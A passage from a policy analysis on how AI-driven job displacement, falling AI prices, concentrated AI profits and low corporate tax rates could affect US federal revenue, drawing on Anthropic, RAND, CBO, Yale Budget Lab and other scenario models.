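In September, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published three scenarios that define displacement more clearly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent work in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest, such as electricians and construction workers, do work that AI doesn't affect in the model.

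The analysis first multiplies the share of all work that AI can do by the share of that work people actually use it for. In the middle scenario, called substantial change, AI can do 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 and people use it for 40 percent of those, so AI is involved in 12 percent of all tasks.

AI does nine of those 12 tasks alone and helps a person with the other three. In the model, people gain one new task for every four that AI takes over, so they lose about seven tasks on net. They also finish the three shared tasks faster. Because the work becomes cheaper, customers want more of it, and only about half of the labor saved becomes surplus.

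Far fewer than 7 percent of workers would have to change occupation, because economic growth also raises demand for the work that AI doesn't do, including the remaining cognitive work. By a rough calculation from the model's assumptions, about 3 percent of all workers would have to leave cognitive jobs.

Those workers then have to find jobs in the other group. In the model, this is harder than an ordinary job search, because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Pay in cognitive jobs also adjusts slowly, and companies lay people off while it remains too high to keep everyone.

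| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI in 2030 | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 that AI takes over | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Labor share in 2030 | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
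| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios, assign them no probabilities, and say that nobody can yet rule any of them out. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labor share falls by about four percentage points a year, more than twice the largest one-year drop in the series Long uses for ITIF. In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

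The substantial scenario is especially useful for judging RAND's estimate because AI is involved in 12 percent of tasks, which is within RAND's range, but by 2030 instead of over 15 years. Even so, unemployment reaches only 4.6 percent. In RAND's scenarios without new jobs, a tenth of the workforce permanently loses its work. That is worse for employment than even Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which unemployment rises by about eight percentage points.

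The model may be too optimistic, though. It leaves out the drop in spending when people lose their pay, which Price and Suresh expect to hurt other businesses. It also assumes that robots don't advance quickly, and faster progress could reduce the physical jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to find.

Low unemployment wouldn't necessarily protect the budget. In RAND's extreme scenario, if pay adjusted immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, their wages would be 2.8 percent higher, but unemployment would reach 24 percent. The government would lose income and payroll tax from cognitive workers in both cases.

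### What the public and economists expect

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults in August what they expected from AI, and used their answers as inputs to the model. The median respondent expects AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030. People would use it for 40 percent of the work it can do, and it would do about half of that work without a person.

These answers lead to almost the same result as the substantial scenario, with cognitive employment down 4.2 percent and overall unemployment at 4.6 percent. The public is more pessimistic about finding new work. Respondents, who were told that a normal job search takes about three months, gave a median estimate of about eight months for someone displaced by AI.

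Responses vary widely around the median. For tasks that suit AI, 49 percent of respondents think it will at least double the speed of the work, but about 30 percent think it won't save any time. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for the model, so the results may not represent everyone surveyed.

Economists in a separate survey expect unemployment to stay around 5 percent even at midcentury, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The 10 million in the title applies to a scenario of rapid AI progress and is well below the 17 million workers in RAND's scenarios. Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* reports that the economists put the chance of such progress by 2030 at 14 percent.

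Economists are less confident about how many people will still want or be able to work. The median economist expects labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall by 1.6 percent over five years. The most pessimistic tenth expect it to be below 45 percent in 2050 if AI advances rapidly. People who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed, but they pay no labor taxes.

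### What has happened by late 2026

National figures show no sign yet of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in September, the same as in June, although employers added only 29,000 jobs that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and that employment among people of prime working age was near its highest in decades.

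The effects might still be small partly because adoption is limited. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. These firms employed 32 percent of workers but used AI for only some of their tasks. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume, according to a September article in Fortune (2026).

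The best evidence that AI affects employment comes from the payroll company ADP's records, which cover millions of workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used these records through June 2026 to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. It found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

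Part of the 19 percent gap can come from job growth in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in both groups had started at 100 and grown to 110 in less exposed occupations, a 19 percent gap would put employment in exposed ones at about 89. Fortune (2026) reported in June that employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations was falling by 3.8 percent a year in ADP data through April. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 0.2 percent in a year.

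The gap has grown from 13 percent in the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, to 16 percent in that November's update (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025). The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers have since expanded their data, but the researchers also describe the gap as widening steadily.

AI is a plausible cause. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points out that junior jobs often involve routine research, analysis and writing, much of which AI can now do. The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helped workers. The gap remained after the researchers excluded technology companies and accounted for remote work and higher interest rates.

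*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* doesn't claim to show that AI caused the gap, and it gives several reasons for caution: the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

**Unemployment in exposed jobs.** Anthropic researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers highly exposed to AI, though they found some signs of slower hiring of young people. Anthropic economist Peter McCrory reached the same conclusion about unemployment using newer government data. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its products don't destroy jobs, but the unemployment finding fits the national figures.

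The two sets of results are compatible. The ADP gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more layoffs. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a restaurant job counts as employed. One who has never had a job may count as unemployed, but the statistics don't assign that person an occupation.

Layoff counts would not show this either. *A dismal job market means Americans are stuck with only one option* (Pringle, 2026) describes a labor market in which companies are hiring and firing few people. Even a rise in layoffs would be hard to interpret, since companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

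The cost to the budget so far is probably tiny. If half a million young people missed out on jobs paying $60,000 a year and earned nothing elsewhere, the government would lose about $7 billion a year in labor taxes, or about 0.02 percent of GDP. The bigger risk is that companies later extend these cuts to experienced workers, or that people who never got a first job don't become well-paid professionals in their thirties.

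### Finding another job, and at what pay

People who lose a job usually earn less in the next one. Korinek and colleagues put the loss at 10 to 20 percent, based on decades of research on layoffs, and note that it falls mainly on people who change occupation. Their model omits this loss, so a displaced analyst who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage.

Whether displaced workers find new jobs matters far more to the federal budget than a typical pay cut does. A pay cut of 10 to 20 percent would reduce labor taxes on the $200,000 analyst in the earlier example by about $5,900 to $13,800 a year. If AI displaced a tenth of all workers and each found a job with such a cut, the government would lose roughly $35 billion to $70 billion a year. In RAND's scenarios where displaced workers find no new jobs, the government loses about $400 billion to $490 billion.

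Displaced workers also lose more earnings when unemployment is high. Korinek and colleagues cite a study by the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter of men who had spent at least three years at a larger company before a mass layoff. The men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment is almost 12 percent.

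David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that competition from Chinese imports raised unemployment and lowered wages in the parts of the United States whose factories made competing goods. Many people there also stopped looking for work. Korinek and colleagues use this example to show that the gains from economic change mostly don't reach the losers on their own, even when they are large enough to compensate them.

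AI could be easier to adjust to than import competition, because office jobs are spread across cities with many kinds of employers. But a displaced paralegal may find that AI has also reduced hiring in accounting, marketing and customer service, whereas a furniture maker who lost a job to imports could look for work in industries that imports hadn't affected.

**AI may also do the new jobs.** In the past, new kinds of work replaced much of the work that machines took over. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but made up for only about half of them from 1987 to 2017. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, argues that AI will take many of the new jobs too, because companies can adapt it to new kinds of work. This is the strongest reason to doubt that new work will again replace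 much of what is lost. If a company invents a new service and can train AI to provide it as quickly as it can train people, the service may create few jobs.

Economists have predicted large job losses before and been wrong. In 2017, Frey and Osborne put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation. They gave accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation at least a 97 percent probability of computerization, but employment in these services grew by 19 percent over the next seven years, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). Anthropic's researchers note that a well-known study judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring, but that most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate a decade later.

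These failures show that a job can survive even when a machine can do some of its tasks. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do most of a job. Accounting software did the arithmetic, but people still had to question clients and decide how to treat an unusual expense. An AI agent that also did those things would leave much less for the accountant to do.

### Whether high earners are hit first

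Research on exposure partly supports Wenger and his colleagues' view that AI will hit highly paid workers hardest. Anthropic's researchers found that workers in the most exposed occupations are more likely to be highly paid, older, female and more educated. RAND's 2023 study also found that exposure was highest toward the upper end of the wage distribution.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* finds that exposure to AI peaks in occupations around the 80th percentile of earnings, where AI could automate about half of the work on average. The highest-paid occupations are less exposed, and the lowest-paid are the least exposed.

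The loss of revenue depends heavily on what displaced workers earned, because the government collects less than half as much in labor taxes on a $100,000 salary as on a $200,000 one. If most of them earned closer to $100,000, a given number of lost jobs will reduce revenue much less than RAND's emphasis on the top tenth of earners suggests.

So far, the people losing out have mostly been young, and few earn high salaries. Senior lawyers and managers may benefit for a while if AI does the work of their junior staff. But if they lose their jobs, they may have more trouble changing careers. Few jobs outside the cognitive occupations would match a lawyer's pay. When unemployed managers and professionals find a job, it is outside those occupations only 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers.

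RAND's premise is a reasonable account of which jobs AI could eventually do, but there is little evidence yet that high earners are losing work first.

### Data that would settle the question

In Anthropic's model, almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so low unemployment in 2026 is consistent with all of them. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI improves and spreads, though a recession or another shock could hide the early signs.

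Falling employment among experienced workers in exposed occupations would be an early sign of broader displacement, especially if companies began laying them off instead of just hiring fewer beginners. A rise in unemployment among cognitive workers from 2.9 percent toward 4.5 percent by 2030 would fit the substantial scenario. Labor force participation is also worth watching.

Surveys of companies could show how much of their work AI does alone. New job categories would show whether people are getting new tasks to replace the ones AI takes over, provided that companies don't soon give the new tasks to AI too.

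None of these figures shows what happens to individual workers after their jobs disappear. To find out, researchers would need to use payroll or tax records to follow people from exposed occupations for several years and compare them with similar workers in less exposed ones. RAND's scenarios with new jobs would be the better guide to revenue if most of the exposed workers were back near their old pay within a year or two, while the scenarios without new jobs would be better if many had no earnings after three years.

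## Whether AI's gains become profits or lower prices

Corporate tax can replace lost labor taxes only if the money employers save on wages becomes profit. So far, AI prices look more like RAND's case where AI is sold at cost, but profits at the largest technology companies look more like its monopoly case.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Their research group, Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

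The price of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new. It falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies may briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology push the price down.

How fast costs fall also depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving math problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another.

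If the $80,000 AI system in the claims analyst example fell in price at Epoch's average rate, it would cost about $6,200 after one year, close to the at-cost price of $5,000. The price of the finished work would probably fall more slowly. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work also involves repeated attempts, checks and a person who approves the result.

### Cheaper tasks, higher spending

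Epoch's estimate is for a fixed level of ability. It does not measure the average price customers pay, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes. Many customers switch to a better model when one comes out. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which a task becomes very cheap once an open model can do it, while many people keep paying for the most intelligent model because it can do more valuable tasks.

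Total spending has therefore risen while the price of a given task has dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than five times as much as a year earlier.

Once AI can do a job, the price of a fixed level of AI ability matters most for tax revenue. Processing an insurance claim doesn't get much harder each year, so an insurer can keep using the same level of ability as its price falls. An AI company can charge a high price only for work AI has just become able to do.

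A rough calculation shows how much falling prices could reduce corporate tax revenue. Suppose AI displaces 1.1 million workers a year, each paid $100,000, and the AI company makes a profit of $75,000 on each job for one year before the price falls to cost. Its profit is about $83 billion a year, and the corporate tax on that is about $17 billion. If monopoly prices lasted, after 15 years the company would be earning that profit on about 17 million jobs, for a total of about $1.3 trillion a year, and the tax would be about $270 billion.

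### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models limit how long a company can charge a premium, because many companies can download and sell the same model and compete on price.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first matched the score of the best open one. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has shown no clear trend since 2024: Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

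Other comparisons give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers computer security skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares tests with public questions to tests with secret ones.

| What the comparison covers | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | 3 months | Raschka |
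| General ability, best American open model | 6 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Computer security | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The longer lag on private tests may better reflect the lag in paid work, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A ten-month lead is still short compared with the 15 years in RAND's displacement estimate.

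Prices support the same conclusion. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model in September scored slightly below the closed leader and cost 60 percent as much. By comparison, if the leader charged $80,000 for work an open model could do for $5,000, the open model would cost about 6 percent as much.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok thinks open models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper to run at a given level of ability. The leaders might then keep their customers, but at low prices, which would leave little profit per task to tax.

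Government policy could lengthen the lead. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights this year and decided against it.

### What the leading AI companies earn

The third-quarter figures below come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently, so their revenues are not strictly comparable.

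| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −$10.9 billion | About +$2.5 billion |
| Adjusted margin | −109% | 15% |
| Adjusted margin in the second quarter | −150% | 19% |

Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations. With those included, the company had an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

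AI companies' losses do not prove that they sell AI at cost, because the companies also spend heavily on developing their next models. OpenAI could charge several times what it costs to run its models and still lose money.

A high margin would not prove monopoly pricing. If AI that replaced an analyst paid $100,000 cost $5,000 to run and sold for $10,000, the AI company would have a margin of 50 percent over its running costs. But only $5,000 of the old salary would become its profit, and the corporate tax on that would be $1,050. RAND's monopoly scenarios require the price of AI to stay close to the wages it replaces.

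AI companies compete on price to some extent. Dina cites a Bloomberg report attributing OpenAI's growth partly to aggressive price cuts. Anthropic says price reductions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That is less than 4 percent of its third-quarter revenue, so most of its prices held up reasonably well over those few months.

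Investors' money may also be keeping prices low. Nils Lehr suggested in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that the price decline would look much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. OpenAI would have had to roughly double its prices to break even in the third quarter, assuming that customers bought just as much. But at a 13-fold annual decline, doubling prices would reverse only about three and a half months of price cuts. Subsidies could therefore be lowering prices without explaining most of the fall.

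### Profits from chips, cloud computing and using AI

Much of what customers pay for AI goes to the companies that supply computing power. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), citing Anthropic's stock market filing, reports that computing and infrastructure cost the company about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58 percent of revenue. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

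These suppliers have considerable power over prices while computing is scarce. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. The third-quarter figures work out to about $1.71. Anthropic attributes the drop to short-term computing contracts, which cost about $5 billion that quarter and are much more expensive than its long-term ones.

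The long-term contracts are concentrated too. Tully counts seven, worth $630 billion in total, with partners that include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of that amount, so it will have to pay these partners even if competition eliminates its profit.

The cost of running a model includes the profits of chipmakers and cloud companies, so a few companies could earn economic rent from AI even if it seems to sell at cost. However, if running the AI that replaced the analyst cost $5,000 and half of that was suppliers' profit, the government would have only $2,500 of profit to tax. The suppliers' advantage may also shrink. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's alternative to Nvidia's chips, doubled between the second and third quarters.

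Companies that use AI could keep more of the savings. If an insurer with few competitors replaced the analyst for $5,000 and left its premiums unchanged, its profit would rise by about $95,000, and the government would collect about $20,000 in corporate tax. AI sold at cost lowers consumer prices only if the companies that buy it compete with one another. AI may increase competition by making it cheaper to start a rival firm, but a new insurer would still need a license and the capital to pay claims.

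The large technology companies both sell and use AI, and their profits are growing quickly. Amazon's profit rose 45 percent in 2025 to $89 billion, Quartz reported. This growth is weak evidence about AI because some of it came from ordinary retail and advertising, but it does show that falling AI prices have not yet eroded the largest companies' profits.

### Why high profits can bring in little tax

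Amazon's federal tax bill fell from $9 billion to $1.2 billion in the same year. The table also uses Gardner's *Meta's Federal Tax Rate Hits an All-Time Low* (2026) and *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (2026). The last row comes from a broader ITEP study of profitable companies.

| 2025 | Profit | Federal income tax | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $89 billion | $1.2 billion | 1.4% |
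| Meta | $79 billion | About $2.8 billion | 3.5% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together | $315 billion | About $15 billion | 4.9% |
| 706 profitable US corporations | – | – | 10.4% |

At the full 21 percent rate, the four companies would have paid about $66 billion. The $51 billion difference equals about 11 percent of all corporate tax receipts in fiscal 2025.

Expensing is a large part of the explanation. Suppose a cloud company earns $100 billion before equipment costs and buys $60 billion of servers that last six years. It tells its shareholders that the servers cost $10 billion that year and reports a profit of $90 billion. On its tax return, it deducts the full $60 billion, leaving $40 billion taxed at 21 percent. It owes $8.4 billion, or about 9 percent of its reported profit.

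If the company bought no servers the following year and earned the same amount, it would owe $21 billion in tax, or 23 percent of its reported profit. The tax stays postponed as long as spending on equipment keeps growing.

Capital spending is still growing fast. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Amazon's plan is about two and a half times its 2025 profit. If the four companies spent half of the combined $740 billion on equipment in the United States, they could deduct $370 billion immediately, reducing or postponing their taxes by up to $78 billion.

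The 15 percent minimum tax recovers some of this. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law* reports that it reduced Meta's gains from the 2025 tax law by $16 billion. But a company's rate can still fall far below 15 percent, as Meta's did at 3.5 percent, because the minimum tax also allows fast deductions for equipment.

The government recovers some tax from the companies that sell the equipment. Nvidia had $6.8 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, compared with $18.7 billion for Microsoft and $17.4 billion for Amazon, according to ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026). Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them, so it has much less equipment to deduct. The profits of its Asian manufacturers are mostly taxable abroad.

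The 2025 rates are probably unusually low because the new law let companies take a one-time deduction for leftover research costs from 2022 to 2024. Other tax breaks, such as research credits, reduce tax permanently, so payments may not return to 21 percent of profit even after the investment boom ends.

Low tax rates make it harder to pay for income support out of AI profits. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) models a universal income that costs 11 percent of GDP. If the public receives 15 percent of the returns on AI capital, AI has to become five to six times as productive as existing automation to pay for it. If the public receives 33 percent, AI has to be only three times as productive. Concentrated markets lower the requirement because they leave more profit to tax. But the four technology companies now pay only about 5 percent.

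### Which scenario fits late 2026

Current conditions most closely match the scenario of at-cost pricing with new jobs. Unemployment is low, the price of a given level of AI capability is falling quickly, and open-weight models trail the leading models by months. The match is imperfect because profits at the largest technology companies are rising, whereas Price and Suresh expect cheap AI to undercut many firms.

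The evidence also comes from a small market. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined third-quarter revenue amounts to about $108 billion a year, or less than 0.4 percent of GDP. Companies now competing for customers could raise prices later, especially if some rivals ran out of money and left the market.

If displaced workers stopped finding jobs under present pricing, the budget would move toward RAND's worst case. Several figures would show a shift toward monopoly pricing instead:

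- The open-weight lag grows to a year or more, particularly on private tests.
- The price of AI for a given job stops falling and settles near the wage it replaces.
- AI companies' margins rise well above Anthropic's 15 percent while their prices hold steady.

Profit margins and consumer prices in industries such as insurance, accounting and software would show whether the companies that use AI are keeping the savings. The best test of why technology companies pay so little corporate tax will come when their spending on data centers levels off. If they still paid only about 5 percent of their profits in tax, deducting data center costs upfront could no longer be the main reason, and Congress would have to look at permanent tax breaks and profits moved abroad.

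## Whether faster growth makes up for lost wage taxes

In RAND's monopoly case without new jobs, the government loses revenue equal to about 1.3 percent of GDP. To recover those dollars, the economy would have to grow roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a year faster for 15 years. AI could plausibly add that much growth, but it would have to come on top of what budget forecasters already expect, and supporting the people who lost their jobs would require still more.

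### The growth CBO already expects from AI

According to Dynan and colleagues, CBO assumes in its projections that AI will raise annual growth in total factor productivity by 0.1 percentage points over the next decade. Total factor productivity measures how much businesses produce from a given amount of labor and capital. CBO hasn't published a figure for later years.

That is a small boost. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth a year would make GDP about 5 percent larger after ten years, so an extra 0.1 points would make it about 1 percent larger. Gaudette and Moller (2026) point out in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* that CBO raised its forecast of average GDP growth from 1.6 to 1.8 percent a year in its 2026 outlook, partly because of AI. CBO still expects federal debt to reach 175 percent of GDP by 2056.

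CBO already counts on ordinary economic growth and still projects rising debt, so only growth beyond its forecast can make up for lost labor taxes. This weakens ITIF's argument that growth protects the tax base. Long calculates that revenue will keep rising in dollars unless the labor share falls sharply, but that calculation relies on ordinary growth.

Douglas Elmendorf ran CBO from 2009 to 2015 and wrote the July paper with Dynan and Sheiner. He told the news service The Center Square that he would now assume a bigger boost from AI than CBO does, but that nobody can know the right number.

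A somewhat bigger boost to growth would not change the outlook much. Gaudette and Moller combined productivity estimates from the Penn Wharton Budget Model with CBO's budget rules of thumb. They found that AI would reduce federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035, or roughly 1 percent of GDP. They give two figures for the drop in the 2035 deficit, 0.1 and 0.3 percent of GDP.

### What the budget models assume

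Other researchers have modeled much faster growth. Dynan and colleagues look furthest ahead, to 2056. They add AI's effects to CBO's long-term projection and assume that Congress doesn't respond. Productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster in their first three scenarios and a full percentage point faster in the fourth, which also has the most job losses.

The Budget Lab at Yale has estimated debt in 2035 if productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). In a second Budget Lab analysis, from July, John Iselin and Ryan Nunn estimate federal revenue in 2030 if AI also reduces labor's share of income.

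*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) models a once-in-a-generation productivity boom over ten years. It compares a broad boom with one that disrupts the labor market, one that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower federal debt, supported the work.

The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with sharing the gains from AI, simulated six scenarios for an average OECD country. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, describes the results, which are the most pessimistic of the group.

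| Model | Horizon | Growth | Job losses | Who gets the gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, monopoly pricing, no new jobs | Not tied to a year | None added | 10% of workers | Mostly AI companies | Revenue lower by 1.3% of GDP |
| Dynan and colleagues, scenario 1 | 2056 | +0.5 points a year | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | Debt of 136% of GDP instead of 175% |
| Scenario 2 | 2056 | +0.5 points a year | None | Top fifth of households | Debt of 126% |
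| Scenario 3 | 2056 | +0.5 points a year | 2% of workers | Top fifth of households | Debt of 126% |
| Scenario 4 | 2056 | +1 point a year | 6% of workers | Capital owners in the top fifth | Debt of 126% |
| Budget Lab at Yale, May | 2035 | Productivity up 2.5% a year | None, or a smaller labor force | Not specified | Debt of 100% of GDP, or 108–112% with a smaller labor force, instead of 118% |
| Budget Lab at Yale, July | 2030 | GDP up 3.3% a year | Not specified | Increasingly capital owners | Revenue up to $216 billion higher |
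| Harris and colleagues | 2036 | Once-in-a-generation boom | Up to about 6 million fewer workers | Shift toward capital owners | Deficit lower by 4–5% of GDP, or less than half that after offsetting costs |
| Ieong and colleagues | 10 years | Varies | Varies | Partly foreign companies and consumers | Revenue flat to 15% lower |

The growth figures in the table use different measures. Dynan and colleagues' figures are for total factor productivity, Yale's May figure is for output per worker or hour, and its July figure is for GDP.

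The revenue loss in RAND's analysis, 1.3 percent of GDP, is about 8 percent of federal revenue, in the middle of Ieong and colleagues' range. Unlike the United States, the average country in their study has few leading AI companies, so much of the profit goes abroad, where its government can't tax it. But it probably has a VAT, which the United States lacks and which would hold up better than a wage tax if income shifted to profits. Their results are therefore a poor guide to the size of any US loss, though they show that faster growth doesn't guarantee higher revenue.

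### Why growth reduces debt

In Dynan and colleagues' first scenario, debt in 2056 is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than in CBO's projection. Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only two of those points. Slower growth in spending relative to GDP accounts for 30, and the remaining seven come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt.

Revenue contributes so little because it grows at about the same pace as the economy. Some people move into higher tax brackets as their incomes rise, but after 30 years this adds only 0.14 percent of GDP to revenue, about a tenth of the loss in RAND's monopoly case. Faster growth can replace lost dollars, but it barely raises the share of GDP that the government collects.

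Spending falls behind GDP partly because the law ties new retirees' Social Security benefits to wages and existing retirees' benefits to prices. If AI made wages 5 percent higher in 2036 than they would otherwise have been, without changing prices, a person retiring that year would get a benefit about 5 percent larger. Someone who had retired ten years earlier would get nothing extra. Total Social Security spending would therefore grow less than the economy.

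Medicaid costs fall relative to GDP because fewer people are poor enough to qualify. Dynan and colleagues also follow CBO in assuming that growth does not affect Medicare spending in the first ten years. After that, spending per person rises with GDP.

The assumption about discretionary spending is harder to accept. This spending, which Congress sets each year for defense, education, transportation and other programs, falls from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. Some of the decline would happen without faster growth, because CBO assumes that discretionary spending rises only with inflation for the first ten years.

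Dynan and colleagues note that defense spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other discretionary spending has shown none for six. If Congress keeps to those patterns, they say, the budget improvement from faster growth is at least partly illusory. Elmendorf told The Center Square that growth can improve the budget if the government does nothing about the disruption from AI, but that he neither expects nor recommends that.

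### When the gains go to owners

Iselin and Nunn's upper estimate of the federal revenue gain in 2030 is $216 billion, which already accounts for the shift from labor to capital income. The gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. The shift therefore reduces revenue that year by roughly $216 billion, or about 0.6 percent of GDP.

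By a rough calculation, if the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year after inflation instead of CBO's average of 1.8 percent, it will be about 6 percent larger by 2030 than CBO projects. If the income shares didn't change, revenue would rise by 6.6 percent and keep up with the economy. With the shift to capital, Iselin and Nunn estimate a gain of only half that, 3.3 percent, so revenue rises in dollars but falls by about 0.4 percentage points as a share of GDP.

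Axios points out that even the full $216 billion is small compared with the $2.2 trillion deficit CBO expects in 2030. In the slow-growth scenario, revenue hardly changes.

Unlike a shift of income to capital, greater inequality among workers raises tax revenue, because high earners pay higher tax rates. In Dynan and colleagues' second scenario, giving all the extra income to the top fifth of households lowers debt by 49 points instead of 39, because their average federal tax rate is 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households.

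RAND's fourth scenario has twice as much extra productivity growth but lowers debt by the same 49 points, because the 15 percent tax rate RAND estimates for capital income cancels the benefit of the faster growth.

Growth that goes to top earners and owners also does little for Social Security, because the payroll tax applies to little of their extra income. Bove (2026) reports in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* that the Social Security trust fund could run out in 2032. An AI boom could shrink the overall deficit and still leave that fund short of money.

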